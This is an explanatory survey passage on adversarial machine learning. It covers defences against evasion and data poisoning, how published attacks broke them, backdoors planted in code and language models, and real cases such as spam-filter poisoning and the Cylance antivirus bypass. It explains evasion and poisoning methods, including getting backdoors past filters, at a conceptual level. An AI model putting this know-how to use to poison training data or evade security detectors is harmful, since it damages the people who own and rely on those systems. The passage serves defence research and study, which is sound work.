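In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), Demontis and colleagues applied the idea to Android malware. They kept the weights of a linear SVM more even by setting upper and lower limits on them, so an attacker had to change more features of an app to evade detection. Pierazzi and colleagues later evaded both the original detector and this hardened version with modified apps.

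Spreading weights evenly doesn't protect against small changes to every pixel, because the effect of such an attack depends on the sum of the absolute weights, however evenly they are spread. The penalty that matches a per-pixel limit is that same sum, and it tends to produce a few large weights and many zeros. Designers should therefore choose a penalty based on whether they expect small changes to every pixel or large changes to a few. Spreading weights evenly in the last layer of a deep network also helps little if small input changes can greatly alter the network's learned features.

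### Noisy answers and hidden gradients

Several defences were meant to keep information from the attacker. A spam filter could occasionally give a wrong answer at random, so that First-N and Best-N would misidentify which words are good. Lowd and Meek argued that an attacker would simply send more test messages and average the answers. If the filter is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently for each message, the majority verdict on nine copies is wrong only about 2 per cent of the time. The filter's owner also has to accept the wrong answers on real mail.

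Limiting the noise to messages near the threshold would cause fewer errors, but the inconsistent answers would reveal the threshold to the attacker. Averaging also works against neural networks. HopSkipJump, for instance, estimates a direction from the labels of many randomly changed inputs.

White-box attackers need gradients, and many defences for deep networks made these useless. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient is zero. An attacker can get round this by rounding the pixels as usual when computing the network's output, but ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still points in a useful direction.

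*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used methods like this in its study of nine defences presented at a single conference as resistant to white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. When a defence changed the image at random, the attackers averaged the gradient over many random changes. The two defences that did not rely on hidden gradients were forms of adversarial training.

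Surrogate attacks on decision forests, which have no gradients, had already shown that hiding gradients is weak protection. Biggio and Roli point out that surrogates also defeat gradient hiding in deep networks, including those trained with defensive distillation.

### Rejecting unusual inputs

Another defence is to refuse any input that looks unlike the training data. A spam filter, for example, might look for lists of unrelated words. Lowd and Meek expected spammers to respond by copying paragraphs rich in good words from the internet, or by using a language model to write sentences around those words. Tang and Li's test on neural filters suggests that such sentences evade the filters about as well as bare lists do.

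A designer can make an SVM with an RBF kernel reject inputs that are far from the examples of every class. This stops attacks that rely on empty regions of the feature space, where the classifier's score is unreliable. A tighter distance limit rejects more attacks but also more legitimate inputs. The defence doesn't stop an attacker who closely imitates another class. For example, the density term in the 2013 attack tends to move malicious files out of the region that such a defence rejects.

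Biggio and Roli report that a large enough change to the pixels can make an adversarial example's learned features in a deep network indistinguishable from those of ordinary images in another class. When that happens, rejection based on those features can't work, and the designer has to retrain the earlier layers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten published detectors of adversarial images and evaded all of them with attacks designed for the purpose.

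### Testing a defence

Many of these failures came to light only when someone designed an attack for the specific defence. Designing such an adaptive attack takes skill and time for each defence. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a minimum test that takes less work. It runs four attacks without tuning, three that follow gradients and one, Square Attack, that does not. RobustBench uses AutoAttack for its rankings.

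Croce and Hein retested published defences on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy under attack fell from the reported 32.32 per cent to 0.28 per cent for one defence, and from 66.9 to 26.93 per cent for another. Two of the best adversarially trained networks lost far less, falling from 62.5 to 59.53 per cent and from 56.30 to 56.03 per cent. Adversarial training is still no guarantee of robustness, and *Auto-ART* (2026) notes that TRADES, a widely used variant, can hide gradients under some settings.

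A fixed set of attacks can also miss a weakness specific to a new defence, as the result for MeanSparse suggests. In adaptive tests of language-model defences in 2025 and 2026, attackers similarly got past most of the defences, including many that had seemed nearly perfect against fixed lists of attacks.

### Randomised smoothing

A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every attack within its budget, including those not yet invented. Exact certificates already existed for trees and small networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) presented a certificate that works for large networks. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label.

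Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and a share p of noisy copies, more than half, gets the winning label. Then no change with a Euclidean length below

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, r is about 0.58.

The proof covers every classifier that would give the winning label to the same share of noisy copies. The easiest of these to fool has a flat boundary, like a linear classifier's, at distance r from the image, so all the others are safe to at least that distance. Since the proof makes no assumption about the model, smoothing also works for an SVM or a forest on continuous features.

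Adding noise helps defend neural networks against evasion, although it failed to protect spam filters. The defender averages the network's answers on noisy copies of the input before returning one, and the robustness guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the whole procedure.

The program can only estimate p, so the certificate holds with high probability. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the largest distance the program can certify with 99.9 per cent confidence is about 3.8σ. More noise would increase this distance, but it would also hide details the network uses and so reduce accuracy.

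The certified distances are also small compared with the usual per-pixel budget. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing each by 8 levels out of 255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 1.74. With σ at 0.25, the largest distance certifiable with 100,000 copies is about 0.95, so the certificate can't cover every attack in the standard test.

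## Which defences against poisoning carried over?

Poisoned examples do no harm until a model trains on them, so the owner of a filter can look for them first. The owner can test how each example affects the model, discard examples that look odd, use a training method that limits the influence of a few bad examples, or train many models and combine their votes. Researchers tried all four defences on simple models and later on deep networks.

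### Testing each example's effect

Nelson and colleagues proposed a test called reject on negative impact (RONI) together with their attacks on SpamBayes. To judge a new message, the filter's owner draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from existing mail. The owner trains the filter on the 20 with and without the new message, and counts how many more of the 50 it gets wrong when the new message is included. The owner then averages this count over five draws.

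In a trial with seven variants of the dictionary attack and 120 ordinary spam messages, every attack message made the filter lose an average of at least 6.8 of the roughly 25 legitimate messages in each validation set. No ordinary spam message made it lose more than 4.4. A threshold between the two figures caught every attack message with no false alarms, though Nelson and colleagues call the result preliminary.

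The test depends on the training set being small. Suppose a word occurs in 10 per cent of legitimate mail and never in spam. With ten training messages of each class, one attack message containing the word raises the word's raw spam score from 0 to 0.48. With 5,000 of each, it raises the score only to 0.002, a change too small for the test to detect.

RONI could not distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A focused attack targets one future message, such as a competitor's bid, and the validation set contains nothing like that message. Backdoors similarly go undetected because the validation data don't contain the trigger.

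The test is also impractical for large networks. SpamBayes can train on 20 messages by counting words, but a network trained on 20 photographs learns almost nothing, so the owner would have to retrain it on nearly the whole dataset to test each image. At ten minutes per run, leaving out each of 50,000 images in turn would take almost a year. Two runs on identical data can also differ by more than the effect of a single image.

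Koh and Liang's influence formula avoids the retraining and lets the owner rank every example by estimated harm. In the earlier one-weight problem, ten clean points give a weight of 1, and a planted point at x = 4 lowers it to 0.23. The formula divides that point's gradient, 7.7, by the second derivative of the loss, 26, and predicts that removing the point would raise the weight to 0.53, but the true value is 1. For a weaker planted point at x = 1, the prediction is 0.98. The estimate is less accurate for the more harmful point, although it still ranks that point first.

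However, faster calculation doesn't help when poisoning causes errors only on inputs that the validation data doesn't cover. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, note that influence functions don't directly apply to backdoors, which cause no errors on typical test inputs. This kind of testing carried over to neural networks only as an approximation, and mainly against indiscriminate poisoning.

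### Discarding outliers

In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu and colleagues (2008) cleaned the training data of network anomaly detectors. They cut the data into short stretches of time and trained a small model on each. They then ran every model on all the traffic and discarded whatever too many of them classed as abnormal. An attack that lasts an hour corrupts only the models trained on that hour, but an attacker who sends the same poison throughout the collection period can corrupt them all.

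Other sanitisation methods score each training point for oddness, discard the highest-scoring few per cent and train on the rest. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, worked out how much damage any attacker could do to a model protected in this way. Suppose there are n clean points, the attacker adds εn more, and the filter accepts only points in a set F. Training then picks the model θ̂ with the lowest total loss. Losses are never negative, so the loss of θ̂ on the clean points is no larger than its total loss, which in turn is no larger than the total loss of any other model θ. Therefore

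clean loss of θ̂ ≤ clean loss of θ + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y),

where both clean losses are averages and the maximum runs over all points in F. The right-hand side doesn't depend on which points the attacker chose, so it limits every attack. If some θ has an average clean loss of 0.02 and a loss of at most 1.5 on any acceptable point, then 3 per cent poison can raise the clean loss of θ̂ to at most 0.02 + 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.065. An SVM's hinge loss is at least 1 on every misclassified point, so at most 6.5 per cent of the clean points are misclassified.

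The bound is approximate in practice because it relies on new inputs resembling the clean training data and on the filter keeping the clean points that matter. It also requires a convex loss. Training a deep network may stop at a poor model instead of the one with the lowest total loss, and then the argument fails.

Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a filter that used the true average of each class. With 30 planted points per 100 clean ones, they certified an error of at most 7 per cent for telling 1s from 7s and 10 per cent for telling dogs from fish. None of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4 per cent. Film reviews were much easier to attack, where 3 per cent poison raised the error from 12 to 23 per cent. The reviews had 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gave the attacker many ways to build harmful points that the filter would accept.

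In practice, the owner has to calculate the class averages from data that may already be poisoned. With up to 5 per cent poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the defence on the two image datasets. With 30 per cent, the attacker could move the averages and so change which points the filter accepted, which raised the error on digits to 40 per cent. Calculating the bound also requires clean data, so it is mainly useful for choosing a defence in advance.

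### Placing poison where the filter accepts it

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past five filters, each of which discarded 5 per cent of every class. The table shows how much each filter hindered one attack, which used influence functions.

| Filter | Discards points that are | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
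| Distance | far from their class average | Essential, because it limits how far out the poison can be |
| Slab | far from that average along the line joining the two class averages | Lowers the error by a few points |
| Loss | badly fitted by a model trained on all the data | Lowers the error by a few points on the Enron email data |
| Subspace | far outside the main directions of variation | None |
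| Neighbour | far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | None |

Some filters fail if the attacker puts many planted points in the same place. Six identical points each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the neighbour filter accepts them however far they are from everything else. A cluster can also pull the main directions of variation towards itself, and a model is more likely to fit a cluster than a lone point. In theory, grouping the points doesn't weaken the attack. For two-class SVMs and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues proved that copies of two points, one per class, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could, as long as the set of acceptable points is fixed and convex.

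A small amount of poison hardly moves the class averages, so clustering the poisoned points doesn't get them past the distance and slab filters. For these filters, the attack treats the filter's limits as constraints. It moves the poisoned points in the direction that raises the test loss fastest, then moves any point the filter would reject to the nearest position it would accept. For email, a final step rounds the word counts to whole numbers.

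Adding about 41 poisoned messages to the 4,137 in the Enron training set (1 per cent) raised an SVM's error from 3 to 13 per cent. With 3 per cent poison, the strongest attack raised the error to 24 per cent, whichever of the five filters the owner used. None of the previously published attacks that Koh and colleagues tested got past the filters. The new attacks assume the attacker knows the clean data, the test data and the training method. Even with that knowledge, the influence-based attack barely affected the classifier of 1s and 7s. A person might also notice the planted emails, since their word counts need not correspond to readable messages.

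Another of the attacks starts by choosing a bad model, then looks for acceptable points that make training produce it. Gradient Canceling later used much the same approach on neural networks. The attacker can require the planted points to have a low loss under the bad model, so discarding points with a high loss doesn't remove them. Koh and colleagues also found that a stronger penalty on large weights, which helps defend against some kinds of evasion, can make poisoning more harmful. A more constrained model is less able to fit the planted points as exceptions.

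### Outliers in learned features

A backdoor trigger may be a single pixel, which hardly makes a picture an outlier. Tran and colleagues could not detect their poisoned images from the pixels. But a network that has learned the backdoor treats the trigger as strong evidence for the attacker's label, so the trigger has a large effect on the learned features. Their method, called spectral signatures, uses this effect:

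1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. For each label, take the features that a late layer computes for the images with that label, and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its position along that direction, and discard the highest-scoring images. The number to discard is 1.5 times the most that the attacker could have planted.
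5. Train a new network on the remaining images.

Suppose the clean features have a variance of 1 in every direction, and poison makes up 5 per cent of a class and lies 8 units from the clean average. The poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 8², or about 3, to the variance along the line between the two groups, so that direction stands out. If the poison is only 0.5 per cent of the class, it adds 0.3, which natural variation could easily hide. The guarantee that Tran and colleagues proved requires

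‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where μ_D and μ_W are the averages of the clean and poisoned features, σ² is the largest variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. At 5 per cent, the averages must be 11 standard deviations apart, and at 0.5 per cent, 35.

They tested the filter on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images that carried a small mark as the trigger. The filter often removed every poisoned image. In one of the harder cases it missed 57 of 250, but the trigger's success rate still fell from 74.2 to 2.0 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for a network trained on clean data. If the owner allows for 250 poisoned images in every class, the filter discards 3,750 images, nearly all of them clean. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92 to 93 per cent.

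Attackers can avoid leaving such a trace. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on poisoned images that didn't show the trigger and whose features were close to those of clean images in the same class. The filter was given the poisoned class and could discard 135 of its 800 images, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the 100 poisoned ones, and at best it found almost half. Outlier removal carried over well to learned features, but it still fails when the attacker makes the poison hard for the filter to distinguish from clean data.

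### Medians and trimming

An owner can also leave the poisoned points in the training data and use statistics that a minority of bad points cannot move far. Rubinstein and colleagues did this in *Antidote* for the network traffic detector they had poisoned with junk. The original detector used PCA, which relies on variance, while *Antidote* measures variation by the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the measurements from their median.

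Suppose traffic is normally 1 unit above or below its median, and the attacker moves it 20 units from the median in 10 per cent of the intervals. The variance rises from 1 to about 41, so PCA would treat this direction as one of normal variation, but the median absolute deviation stays at 1. The new detector also uses medians to set its alarm threshold. Rubinstein and colleagues found that poisoning had little effect on this detector but badly distorted the original one. The protection fails if the attacker controls more than half the measurements.

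Spectral signatures derive partly from this approach, since Tran and colleagues based them on newer robust statistics for data with many features. They also tried robust training methods from the same literature, but these were designed to protect overall accuracy and did not reliably detect backdoor examples.

Trimmed regression discards the points that the model fits worst. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), Jagielski and colleagues presented a version called TRIM, for a model owner who knows roughly how many training points are clean. TRIM fits a model to a random subset of that size, then selects the same number of points with the smallest errors from the whole training set and refits the model to them. It repeats the selection and refitting until the errors stop falling.

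In the one-weight problem with a planted point at x = 4, suppose TRIM's first subset contains the planted point and nine of the ten clean ones. The fitted weight is 0.2. The error is 0.8 on each clean point and 1.8 on the planted one, so TRIM drops the planted point and recovers the correct weight of 1. But if the planted point is at x = 12, the fitted weight is −0.02, and the error is 1.02 on each clean point and 0.76 on the planted one, so TRIM keeps the planted point. The owner can prevent this by restricting the range of x, or by trying several starting subsets and choosing the fit with the smallest errors.

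Trimming is also easy to apply to a deep network, by training only on the examples with the lowest loss. But networks can fit backdoor examples very well, because the trigger reliably predicts the label. Trimming would keep poison with a low loss and might discard unusual clean examples, so it is much less reliable for networks than for regression.

### Voting

In bagging, the owner trains many models on random samples of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Biggio and colleagues proposed it as a defence against poisoning in 2011. The usual method draws each sample with replacement until it is as large as the original dataset, so any given point is missing from about 37 per cent of the samples. One planted point can therefore affect about 63 per cent of the models, and with ten planted points, nearly every sample contains at least one. Bagging may still help, because the amount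 of poison varies between samples, but the original defence had no guarantee.

Levine and Feizi (2020) obtained a guarantee against poisoning in *Deep Partition Aggregation* by dividing the training data into k separate parts and training one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on the example itself. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after dividing by k. An attacker can choose which part a planted image goes into, but that image cannot affect any other part.

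Suppose 101 models vote, 80 for "legitimate" and 21 for "spam". One planted message changes the training data of one model. At worst, that model switches from "legitimate" to "spam", which reduces the gap between the two counts by two. Twenty-nine planted messages can therefore reduce the vote to 51 against 50 at worst, and "legitimate" still wins. A thirtieth could reverse the result. In general, if n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, the prediction withstands

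⌊(n₁ − n₂)/2⌋

added or removed examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. (If ties go to the runner-up, subtract one from the gap first.) Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, so it can use up two of the 29.

The owner doesn't need clean data to use this certificate. If the 80 to 21 vote comes from models trained on data with at most 29 planted messages, removing those messages would not change the result either. The proof makes no assumption about what the poison looks like or how the models learn. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not fool models trained without any poison.

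### What the certificate costs

Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, so it is less accurate than a model trained on all of it. Using more models allows a larger vote gap but leaves fewer examples for each one. The table's last column gives the number of added or removed images at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset and number of models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote, no attack | Median certificate |
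|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1,200 models | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| Digits, 3,000 models | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 models | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 250 models | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| Traffic signs, 50 models | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| Traffic signs, 100 models | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

The 509 images are about 0.8 per cent of the digit training set, and the nine images are less than 0.02 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training set. The 70 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 is more than 20 points below that of Tran and colleagues' ordinary network. Training the 3,000 digit models takes about 13.5 hours on one graphics processor, though the owner can train them in parallel. Every prediction also requires running all the models.

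Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then share features learned from the unlabelled images, which the attacker hasn't touched. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached 89.02 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a median certificate of 392 changed labels. An attacker who can plant whole images could poison the shared features too.

Later methods improved the certificates. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example in several models, assigned by a fixed rule. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs at least m clean examples to make a prediction accurately, a training set of N examples can withstand a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/m. If this is true, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient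 learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. There may then be little room for further gains without better learning algorithms, such as one that needs only a tenth as many examples and could therefore withstand about ten times as much poison.

Voting carried over from small classifiers to deep networks better than the other defences, in that its guarantee still holds in full. But it would be hard to use for language models. In Souly and colleagues' study, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Withstanding that many would take about 500 models, each trained on one five-hundredth of the text, even if the models always agreed.

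### Filtering text and repairing language models

Researchers have adapted spectral signatures to language models that process program code by checking several directions of variation instead of one. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) cites earlier evidence that spectral signatures have a high success rate in detecting fixed and syntax-based triggers in simple code models. Undetected poison remains a serious risk for code models. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack tested had a 100 per cent success rate, even with 1 per cent of the data poisoned, and the results could mislead developers into preferring the poisoned model.

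Pretraining data are harder to check because the documents have no labels to group them by and the poison can be far rarer. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. If poison were that rare among the examples, Tran and colleagues' guarantee would require a separation of about 1,900 standard deviations.

A cruder filter might catch those documents, because each contained hundreds of random tokens. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, so a developer could discard the strangest 1 per cent and still have over 257 billion. Such a filter would probably miss Hu and colleagues' most effective poison, whose trigger was an ordinary-looking file path. As with the Enron emails, whether filtering works depends on whether the attacker designed the poison with a filter in mind.

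Developers can also check where data come from instead of what they contain. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues suggested publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with each web address in a dataset. Anyone who downloads a replaced image can tell that it has changed, but the check also rejects images that a website has only resized or recompressed. For Wikipedia, they suggested taking snapshots of pages in a random order, or delaying the snapshots so that moderators have time to undo malicious edits. These defences don't stop an attacker whose page was already poisoned when the curators collected it.

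If poisoned data gets through, the developer can try to remove the backdoor from the trained model. In *Fine-Pruning* (2018), Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg removed units that were mostly inactive on clean inputs, which a backdoor may rely on, and then trained the network further on clean data. The further training matters because an attacker who expects pruning can make the backdoor use the same units as ordinary inputs.

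Further training has had mixed results against backdoors in language models. It almost removed Souly and colleagues' backdoor, which made Pythia switch to German, when the training examples directly opposed that behaviour. Hu and colleagues' command-line backdoors, however, survived ordinary clean training. A developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted has to guess which behaviour to train against, much as the owner of a spam filter would have to guess which future message to put in RONI's validation set.

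## What have real attackers done?

Researchers carried out nearly all the attacks described so far, usually on models they had trained themselves. Attacks by criminals are harder to establish, because a spammer who gets past a filter doesn't publish the method, and the filter's owner may never notice. Many supposedly real cases also turn out to be tests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such cases, most of them from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. It puts attacks that academics ran without malice in a separate category, even when the target was a working product, because it is unclear who would want to carry them out maliciously.

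### Spam

Spammers added innocent words to their messages, but people disagreed about whether this helped. Graham-Cumming noticed in 2006 that a company's answer depended on what it sold. Postini and Cloudmark, whose filters were not Bayesian, claimed that added words could defeat Bayesian filters. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, replied that the trick had little if any success, though it was still very common in spam.

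His review relies on experiments, not on records of attacks. In one experiment, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that really were spam fell from 84 to 67 per cent in one test and from 94 to 84 per cent in another.

Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack on a filter that retrained itself on its own classifications. He flooded it with spam messages whose body was a single made-up word. If "viagra" occurs in 20 per cent of spam, then after 100 one-word messages for every real spam message, it occurs in only about 0.2 per cent, so it is weaker evidence of spam. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

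A few months later, *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Guillion and Graham-Cumming, 2006) demonstrated an attack that took much less effort. POPFile counted every repetition of a word. For one user, the word "one" had a probability of 0.536 for legitimate mail and 0.464 for spam, so each occurrence multiplied the odds that a message was legitimate by only 1.15. A thousand occurrences multiplied them by about 10⁶², and the spam got through. If the user then corrected the mistake, the filter recorded a thousand more occurrences of "one" in spam. After three such corrections, with other common words, POPFile blocked an ordinary email that contained those words. Limiting how many times a word can count in one message would stop the attack.

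The best-known trick used by real spammers was to put their text inside pictures, which required no knowledge of any filter's weights. According to Biggio and Roli, spammers began doing this in 2005 and sent large amounts of image spam in 2006 and 2007. Filter makers responded by recognising known spam pictures by their digital fingerprints and extracting the text with character-recognition software. Spammers then added random noise to the pictures, much like the distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs, and researchers responded by training classifiers on simple visual features of the pictures. Image spam has since declined, though Biggio and Roli don't say how much of the decline was due to these defences.

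In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) of Google describes a spammer who noticed that when an email had several attachments of the same kind, Gmail displayed only the last one. He put the names of many reputable websites in an earlier attachment, where the filter could read them but the recipient could not. This was a good word attack with hidden text, so he could add any number of good words without making the message look odd.

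Some of the most advanced spammer groups have also tried to poison Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that the retrained filter would accept more spam. Bursztein counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but doesn't say whether any succeeded. These attackers had an advantage over the one in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes because they could choose the labels as well as the messages.

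Bursztein recommends limiting how much training data any small group of users or addresses can supply, and comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic. He also suggests a fixed set of test messages that a new classifier must classify correctly before it is used. Like the validation set in RONI, this set can only reveal damage to the classifier's performance on the kinds of messages it contains.

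More recent phishing, like image spam, relies on hiding evidence from the classifier instead of trying to outweigh it. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies and that recipients had reported over ten months. To analyse the messages, the researchers had to build a tool that could overcome cloaking, in which a website shows its phishing page to victims and a harmless page to scanners.

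### Tay and Kaspersky

Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay is weaker evidence of poisoning, though writers often cite it as an example. Microsoft withdrew Tay in March 2016, within a day of its launch, because it had posted racist and abusive messages. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users. But Tay would also repeat text on request, which requires no learning. Without a technical account of how Tay learned, nobody outside Microsoft can tell how much users changed the model and how much they only prompted its replies.

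In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two unnamed former employees of the antivirus company Kaspersky Lab that it had tried to make its rivals' products flag harmless files. They said the company had added malicious-looking code to copies of common files and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal, a service that shares suspicious files with antivirus companies. Kaspersky denied the allegation, which remains unproven. If it is true, the aim matched that of an availability attack, but the trick could also have worked on products that simply copied other companies' verdicts.

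### The Cylance bypass

The clearest public case of a classical attack working on a commercial neural network was a demonstration by researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company. Cylance, owned by BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the researchers got malware past it.

The product logged a score for every file, from −1,000 (most malicious) to 1,000 (most harmless). A slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, scored −852. The researchers reverse-engineered the product and found that it computed 7,000 features for each file, then turned them into a score through three matrix multiplications, each followed by a nonlinear function. They read through the code looking for features that would be easy to change, although they had the whole model and could probably have computed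 gradients instead.

Many of the features depended on which text strings a file contained. The product also had a list of exceptions, apparently for programs that the network had misclassified, including the online game Rocket League. The researchers guessed that Cylance had later retrained the network to accept the game, and that the network would therefore treat the game's strings as strong evidence of a harmless file. They copied the strings to the end of Mimikatz, and its score rose to 999. About 60 kilobytes of strings were enough. The same strings got all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 past the product, and close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384.

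According to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, the researchers spent about a week on the project, including writing the post, and did not contact Cylance before publishing.

BlackBerry (2019) replied that this was "not a universal bypass" and affected only one component of the product, in certain circumstances. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The product had other defences, such as memory and script monitoring, but the Skylight researchers had also run altered malware on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing had stopped it.

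In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on software flaws, gives the bypass's reported success rate as about 85 per cent and Cylance's own figure as 50 per cent. Either way, an attacker would need little effort or skill. The Center expected the automatic update of 21 July to stop the published strings, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for similar attacks.

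Skylight reported in September that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance said it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight said it had been unable to check. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) says that the company asked SE Labs, an independent testing firm, to examine the latest version.

### Keeping the malware working

Most changes are harder than adding strings to the end of a Windows program. For example, to add a particular web address to an Android app, Pierazzi and colleagues copy code that contains it from a harmless app, along with everything that code needs. The side effects of the copied code can cancel the gain from adding the address.

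Suppose the web address would lower the malware score by 1.0, but the code around it makes one system call that raises the score by 0.4 and refers to a telephone function that raises it by 0.7. Adding the address with its code then raises the score by 0.1, although the attack looked successful when only the address was counted. If no available piece of code lowers the score enough after side effects, the attacker can't turn the planned change into a working app.

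Pierazzi and colleagues reported that their attack could produce an evasive app in minutes, and called "adversarial-malware as a service" a realistic threat. But Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) found in *DroidBreaker* that pasting in large pieces of code often makes it impossible to rebuild the app. In their example, adding one web address this way also brings in an entire class for handling telephone functions. Another attack tool, ADE, tries to add only the address, but puts it in a storage location that can't hold text, so the app is invalid.

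Scano and colleagues also criticise earlier researchers' tests, most of which checked only that the altered app could be installed and started. Malicious code often runs in the background, so an app can start normally even if the changes have broken its malicious code. Their tool, DroidBreaker, makes smaller changes than earlier tools and compares the app's logs and system calls before and after. They report that it roughly halves the number of detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal. Because their tool competes with the earlier ones, they have an interest in finding fault with them.

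Criminals can avoid much of this difficulty by starting from working malware, making changes they know won't break it and checking the result. Bursztein describes underground services that do this for them. Some test a file against all the major antivirus products, while others disguise it automatically and guarantee it will go undetected.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for attackers using the methods in research papers. It found no real incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

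They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022, the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and passed them to human experts. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the others and found simple tricks that attackers had known for decades.

This sample would probably miss the most successful gradient attacks. It consists of pages near the decision boundary, but an attacker seeking the most confident error would push a page well past that boundary, and the detector would accept it without human review. Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

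Their description of Facebook's spam detection suggests another reason why attackers might not bother. The system has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The top layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The attacker doesn't get an immediate answer, and the answer depends on several layers, whereas First-N and HopSkipJump need a clear answer for each of thousands of inputs.

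Research papers usually measure the effort a black-box attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The third-place team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and found only three that gave any cost in money.

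Biggio and Roli answer such doubts by arguing that a defender who only reacts to known attacks can't prevent new ones, so designers should simulate attacks before they release a system. A white-box test estimates how much damage an attack could do, whether or not anyone has yet caused such damage. Attackers also have little reason to use difficult methods while simple ones work. Spammers added noise to their images only after filters could extract the text from them, so the absence of gradient attacks today is weak evidence about what attackers would do against better defences.

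Attackers may be able to exploit weaknesses that researchers find with gradients, even without using gradients themselves. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that a real attacker could use fuzzing, which means trying random changes and keeping the best. This would probably take more attempts than a gradient-based attack, because the gradient shows which changes matter most. In a 2025 talk, Biggio described a similar gradient-free attack, which pastes parts of harmless programs into malware. His group designed it against machine-learning detectors and was surprised that it also evaded some commercial products on VirusTotal.

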